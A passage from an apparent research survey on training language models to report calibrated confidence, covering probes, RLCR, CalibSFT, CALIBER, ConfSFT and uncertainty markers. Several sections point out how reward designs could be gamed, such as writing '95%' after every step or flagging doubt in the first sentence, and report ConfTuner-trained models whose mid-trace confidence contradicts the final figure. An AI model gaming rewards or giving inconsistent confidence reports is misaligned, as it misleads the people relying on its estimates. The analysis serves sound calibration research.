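The probe also misses firm misconceptions. In a separate test on multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer to some questions regardless of the order of the options. The probe gave those answers an average confidence of 67%.

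### Correctness inside a mathematical trace

The probe in that study read the hidden state only at the end of the trace. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, had already probed intermediate points in long traces on mathematics and logic problems. They cut the traces of six reasoning models at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and merged the pieces so that each contained an intermediate answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash marked each answer right or wrong, and they trained a small probe to predict the mark from the hidden state at the end of each piece.

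ECE was below 10 points in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and at most 14 points in the rest. AUROC was mostly above 70%, and above 90% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME problems. A probe trained in the same way did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, than on the reasoning model built from the same base.

The hidden states held some information about whether an answer would be correct before the model wrote it. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the MATH dataset, the probe judged 79% of answers correctly at the end of a piece of reasoning and 65% a tenth of the way through it. The 65% may largely reflect the difficulty of the problem, which the model can judge from the question.

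Difficulty could also explain much of the overall AUROC. Cheng and colleagues found only one distinct answer in about 87% of their traces. The intermediate answers in such a trace are all right or all wrong, so a probe that could only tell hard problems from easy ones could still rank the answers well. Comparing right and wrong answers within the same trace would show whether the hidden states track the reasoning or only the problem, but Zhang and colleagues' main results don't include that comparison.

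A probe's ranking may also remain useful on new material even when its percentages become meaningless. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe trained on MATH had an ECE of 3 points on MATH and 28 points on the harder AIME problems, although its AUROC fell only to 76%. Xi and colleagues found an even sharper contrast when they applied their TriviaQA probe to the mathematics problems of MATH-500. The probe had a higher AUROC than Qwen3-14B's stated confidence (86% versus 64%) but a much worse ECE (40 points versus 4.5).

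### Writing the probe's score into the trace

A user who sees only text can't run a probe. Xi and colleagues therefore used theirs to make training data, in a method they call probe-guided self-distillation:

1. Sample 20 traces from the reasoning model for each TriviaQA training question, with a stated confidence in each.
2. Run the probe at the last token before the answer, and turn its probability into a whole number from 1 to 100.
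3. Overwrite the model's final confidence with this number. Overwrite any confidence number inside the trace with the same number, and leave the reasoning and the answer alone.
4. Discard traces that contained several confidence numbers or conflicting ones. Have a judge model rate whether the wording fits the new number, and keep only traces with the top rating.
5. Fine-tune the base model, the version from before instruction and reasoning training, on 10,000 of the remaining traces. For Qwen3-14B, the final number counts for more in the loss than other tokens do.

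One trace wrongly gives York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture. The probe put the chance that the answer was right at 66.5%, so the researchers changed both of the trace's confidence figures from 85 to 66 and left the answer unchanged. Without the wording filter, a trace might call something "definitely true" and then give it 35% confidence.

On the three question sets outside the training data, Qwen3-14B's average ECE fell from 54.2 to 11.3 points, and its AUROC rose from 72% to 78%. Ministral-3-8B's ECE fell from 63.4 to 14.0 points. Fine-tuning on traces with their original numbers left Qwen3-14B's ECE at 52.2, so most of its drop in ECE came from the new numbers.

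A simpler training label is the model's success rate on each question, meaning the share of its attempts that were right. The success rate estimated accuracy on the training questions better than the probe did, but training on it produced a worse-calibrated model, with an ECE of 22.7 points on the three outside sets. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they come from information in the hidden states, while the success rate also depends on factors that the hidden states don't encode and that the model has to memorise. Their experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

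Another variant gave every trace of a question the same number, the average of that question's probe scores. This lowered the ECE slightly further, to 9.9 points for Qwen3-14B and 8.9 for Ministral-3-8B. Removing the differences between attempts at a question therefore did not hurt calibration, which again suggests that the model had learned to report how well it generally does on a question.

### What happened to the numbers in the middle

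The same study contains the best evidence on whether training the final confidence report improves the earlier ones. For comparison, Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with ConfTuner, which adjusts only the final confidence. ConfTuner worked well by the usual measures, with an ECE of 12.5 points on the outside sets and an AUROC of 82%, higher than probe-guided training's.

They then looked at the responses, a little over a fifth of the total, that also stated a confidence inside the trace.

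| Qwen3-14B | Responses with a number in the trace | Of these, more than 20 points from the final number |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.9% | 0.5% |
| After probe-guided training | 23.8% | 0.1% |
| After ConfTuner | 22.1% | 28.0% |

In a typical case after ConfTuner training, the model wrote in its reasoning that its confidence was "maybe around 60%" and then gave a final score of 20. Training had improved the final score, but the number in the trace seems to have stayed closer to what the model would have reported before. Anyone reading the trace as the model wrote it would have seen the worse estimate.

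Probe-guided training avoids this conflict only because it gives every confidence number in a training trace the same value, which the probe computes at the end. The model therefore learns to repeat the same confidence within a trace. The label for an early number may also depend on reasoning that the model hasn't yet written.

The filter adds to this effect. It rejects traces with several different numbers, and the judge's instructions count a trace as incoherent if its confidence starts high, drops and then rises again. But confidence should change in that way when a model finds and fixes a mistake. The training data therefore contain few examples of confidence changing in response to the reasoning, as it would have to in a useful step-by-step report.

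### Rewarding the final number

Most other methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model samples several attempts and becomes more likely to write the ones that earn a high reward. Ordinary training of reasoning models gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier score for the stated confidence. Their method is called RLCR, and its reward is

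$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the confidence the model writes after its answer. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81.

One might worry that the model would give answers it knows to be wrong and report 0%, since that makes the second term perfect. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, its average reward is

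$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

Setting *q* equal to *p* maximizes the average reward, which is then *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. The result doesn't hold for every scoring rule. With a logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, reported at 50%, would earn about −0.19 on average, less than the 0 earned by a certainly wrong answer reported at 0%.

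The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, RLCR lowered ECE from 37 to 3 points and raised AUROC from 50% to 69%, while accuracy changed little (63.0% to 62.1%). On six other datasets, ECE averaged 21 points with RLCR and 46 with ordinary reinforcement learning.

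In this version of HotpotQA, the researchers removed one or both relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. A model can earn much of the calibration reward by detecting missing evidence, without checking its reasoning. The reward also doesn't depend on any confidence the model states before the end. A model could write "95%" after every step of every trace and still earn the maximum, as long as the number after its answer was right.

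### Numbers the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually writes. Reasoning models rarely write low ones, and in September 2026 Wang and colleagues showed how this holds training back. For a simplified version of the update, they derive the push on each possible confidence value *i*:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Here *ηᵢ* is the model's raw score for the value, *πᵢ* is the probability of writing it, *uᵢ* is its average reward, and *J* is the average reward over all values. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model writes 95% in 99 of 100 attempts and 40% in the remaining one. The push towards 40% is about 0.003. If the model wrote the two numbers equally often, the push would be 0.076, about 25 times as large.

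During RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise, and the model kept using only a few confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. On the test sets, however, RLCR raised average AUROC on mathematics from 72% to 82%, so the training curve alone makes the problem look worse than it is.

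Xi and colleagues had less success with an RLCR-style reward on Qwen3-14B. Average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% for 437 training steps, while accuracy moved between 69% and 81%. They describe these runs as lightly tuned, so the failure shows only that the method doesn't always work easily.

Wang and colleagues propose CalibSFT, a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 attempts at each question and label each attempt with the average of the question's success rate and the attempt's own result. On a question with a 60% success rate, right attempts get 80% and wrong ones 30%. They select equal numbers of examples for each label so that training covers the whole confidence scale. On wrong attempts, they train the model only on the confidence, to avoid teaching it the faulty reasoning.

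Preparing the model with CalibSFT lowered RLCR's average ECE from 14.5 to 8.6 points on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 on other subjects. AUROC rose by 4 points on mathematics and 2 on other subjects. Both measures also improved with the four other reinforcement-learning methods tested. CalibSFT alone lowered AUROC on the other subjects from 66% to 61%, so it works better as preparation for reinforcement learning than as a replacement for it.

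*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reads the confidence from the probabilities of a dedicated pair of tokens instead of sampling a number. It adjusts those probabilities directly towards the outcome, so a value can improve even if the model would hardly ever have written it. Both remedies still train one confidence value per response.

### One target before the trace and another after it

*CALIBER* comes closer to treating confidence as something that changes. It asks for one number before the trace and one after the answer, and trains them on different targets. With *N* attempts at a problem, where *cⱼ* is 1 if attempt *j* is right, the targets for attempt *i* are

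$$t^{\text{before}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j, \qquad t_i^{\text{after}} = c_i$$

If six of eight attempts succeed, the first target is 75% for all eight. The second target is 100% for the six successful attempts and 0% for the two failed ones. For each reported number, the model receives a reward of 1 minus the squared distance from its target, in addition to the reward for a right answer.

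On held-out mathematics problems, the final confidence report of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CALIBER had an ECE of 2.8 points, compared with 9.2 for RLCR and 5.9 for the best method that reports a single number. Its AUROC was 81%. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the ECE was 2.2 points with CALIBER and 2.9 with RLCR, but RLCR had a slightly higher AUROC.

Swapping the two targets made little difference to the smaller model on mathematics, but it raised ECE for both models on the other three question sets. For the larger model on GPQA, ECE rose from 2.5 to 14.3 points. This makes sense for the number after the answer, because a model can't learn to distinguish correct attempts from incorrect ones when all eight are labeled with the same success rate.

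The difference between the two numbers shows how much a model's confidence changes. On the other question sets, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points over a trace that ended in a right answer and fell by 3.6 over one that ended in a wrong answer. These changes are in the right direction but small. They also don't show when the confidence changed, so a gradual decline and a sudden drop at a faulty step would look the same.

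### Confidence labels that change the reasoning

Even a method that trains only the final number can affect the trace. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, sampled ten solutions to each GSM8K training problem and used the share that were right as the confidence label:

$$\hat{p}(q) = \frac{\text{right answers to question } q}{10}$$

They then fine-tuned two small instruction-tuned models, computing the loss only on the confidence reported after the answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, ECE on GSM8K fell from 20.7 to 5.7 points, and AUROC rose from 51% to 81%.

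The model also began to check its work more often, though nobody had given it examples of checking. About 20% of its solutions contained self-checking, compared with less than 1.5% before, and average solution length rose from 227 to 289 tokens. The checks were most common where the model went on to report low confidence.

With random labels, solutions were 49 tokens shorter than with the real ones and accuracy was 2.1 points lower, which removed most of the gains in length and accuracy. But ECE was only about 5 points higher, so random labels still roughly halved the original ECE, presumably because they stopped the model from always reporting high confidence. A fall in ECE is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to assess its work.

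The checks make the trace more useful to a reader, but they are a change in behaviour, and the study doesn't test whether they appear at the faulty steps.

### Marking doubt during the reasoning

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, compared a confidence number stated at the end with a signal given during the reasoning. To train the number, they used a reward of 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one, where *p* is the stated confidence. This is the same reward that RLCR uses. ECE on factual questions fell from 38.3 to 4.9 points, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

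For the other signal, they told the model to write an "uncertain" marker whenever it was unsure of a fact. The rewards were:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0.0 |

With a chance *p* of being right, the average reward is 7*p* − 2 without the marker and 3.5*p* with it, so using the marker gives a higher average reward whenever *p* is below about 57%.

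On six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but some of that gain probably came from formatting, because the grading relied on a proper answer line and the share of responses with one rose from 59% to nearly 100%.

The first marker could appear anywhere in a response, so the model can signal doubt while it is still reasoning. Guo and colleagues describe the marker as flagging risky steps. However, the reward depends only on the final answer and on how often the marker appears, with a penalty for more than two. A model that put the marker in its first sentence on every hard question would get the same reward as one that put it beside the mistake. The researchers also trained a probe near the first marker that predicted wrong answers, but this doesn't test whether the marked step itself was wrong.

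### Training at many points in the trace

Hosseini and colleagues do train confidence throughout the trace. Their method, ConfSFT, uses the trial-answer probability described earlier, taken at some of the "Wait"s in each trace. It then adds a sentence beginning "my confidence in the answer so far is" and trains the model to complete it with that probability, written as a percentage in steps of two, with the loss computed only on the percentage.

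Four reasoning models were trained on 600 competition problems. On held-out traces, Nemotron-Nano-8B's reports moved much closer to its answer probabilities and covered a much wider range of numbers. The four models also wrote 10% to 19% fewer tokens on average, with no significant change in accuracy, although the training did not reward brevity. Small instruction-tuned models wrote more after confidence training, perhaps because they started with almost no checks, while reasoning models start with many.

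After training, the reports reflected more than position in the trace. When position replaced confidence as the label, Nemotron-Nano-8B's traces became 1% longer instead of 10% shorter. Shuffled confidence labels didn't shorten the traces of either model tested.

ConfSFT comes closer than any of the other methods to matching mid-trace reports to the model's internal confidence. But it trains the reports to match the probability of an answer, which can be high just because the trace already contains that answer. In the train problem, a model that has written 13:15 may give it a probability of 98%. ConfSFT would teach the model to report 98%, even though the slip in sentence 2 has made the answer wrong. The report would match the model's probability but would not help find the error.

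### What each method teaches a wrong attempt

If a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts and one of the four failed attempts is used for training, the methods would give that attempt quite different targets.

| Method | Target for the failed attempt | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0% | After the answer |
| CALIBER | 60%, then 0% | Before the trace, then after the answer |
| Jang and colleagues | 60% | After the answer |
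| CalibSFT | 30% | After the answer |
| Probe-guided training | The probe's score at the end of the trace | After the answer, and at any confidence number in the trace |
| "Uncertain" marker | A higher reward if the marker appears | Anywhere in the trace |
| ConfSFT | The probability of the current trial answer | At selected points in the trace |

None of these targets depends on whether a particular step is valid, so better final calibration is poor evidence of better step-by-step reports, as the conflicting numbers after ConfTuner show. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem in vision-language models, where calibration training improved the final score but did not help it distinguish sound reasoning from flawed reasoning.

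A better target could be the share of continuations from each point that reach the right answer. In the train problem, that share might fall from 90% after sentence 1 to 38% after the slip, and training on both values would push the model to lower its number there. Sampling the continuations would take a lot of compute for long traces, but a few points per trace might be enough. To check whether the reports had improved at individual steps, researchers could ask the same mid-trace question before and after training, on problems the model hadn't seen.
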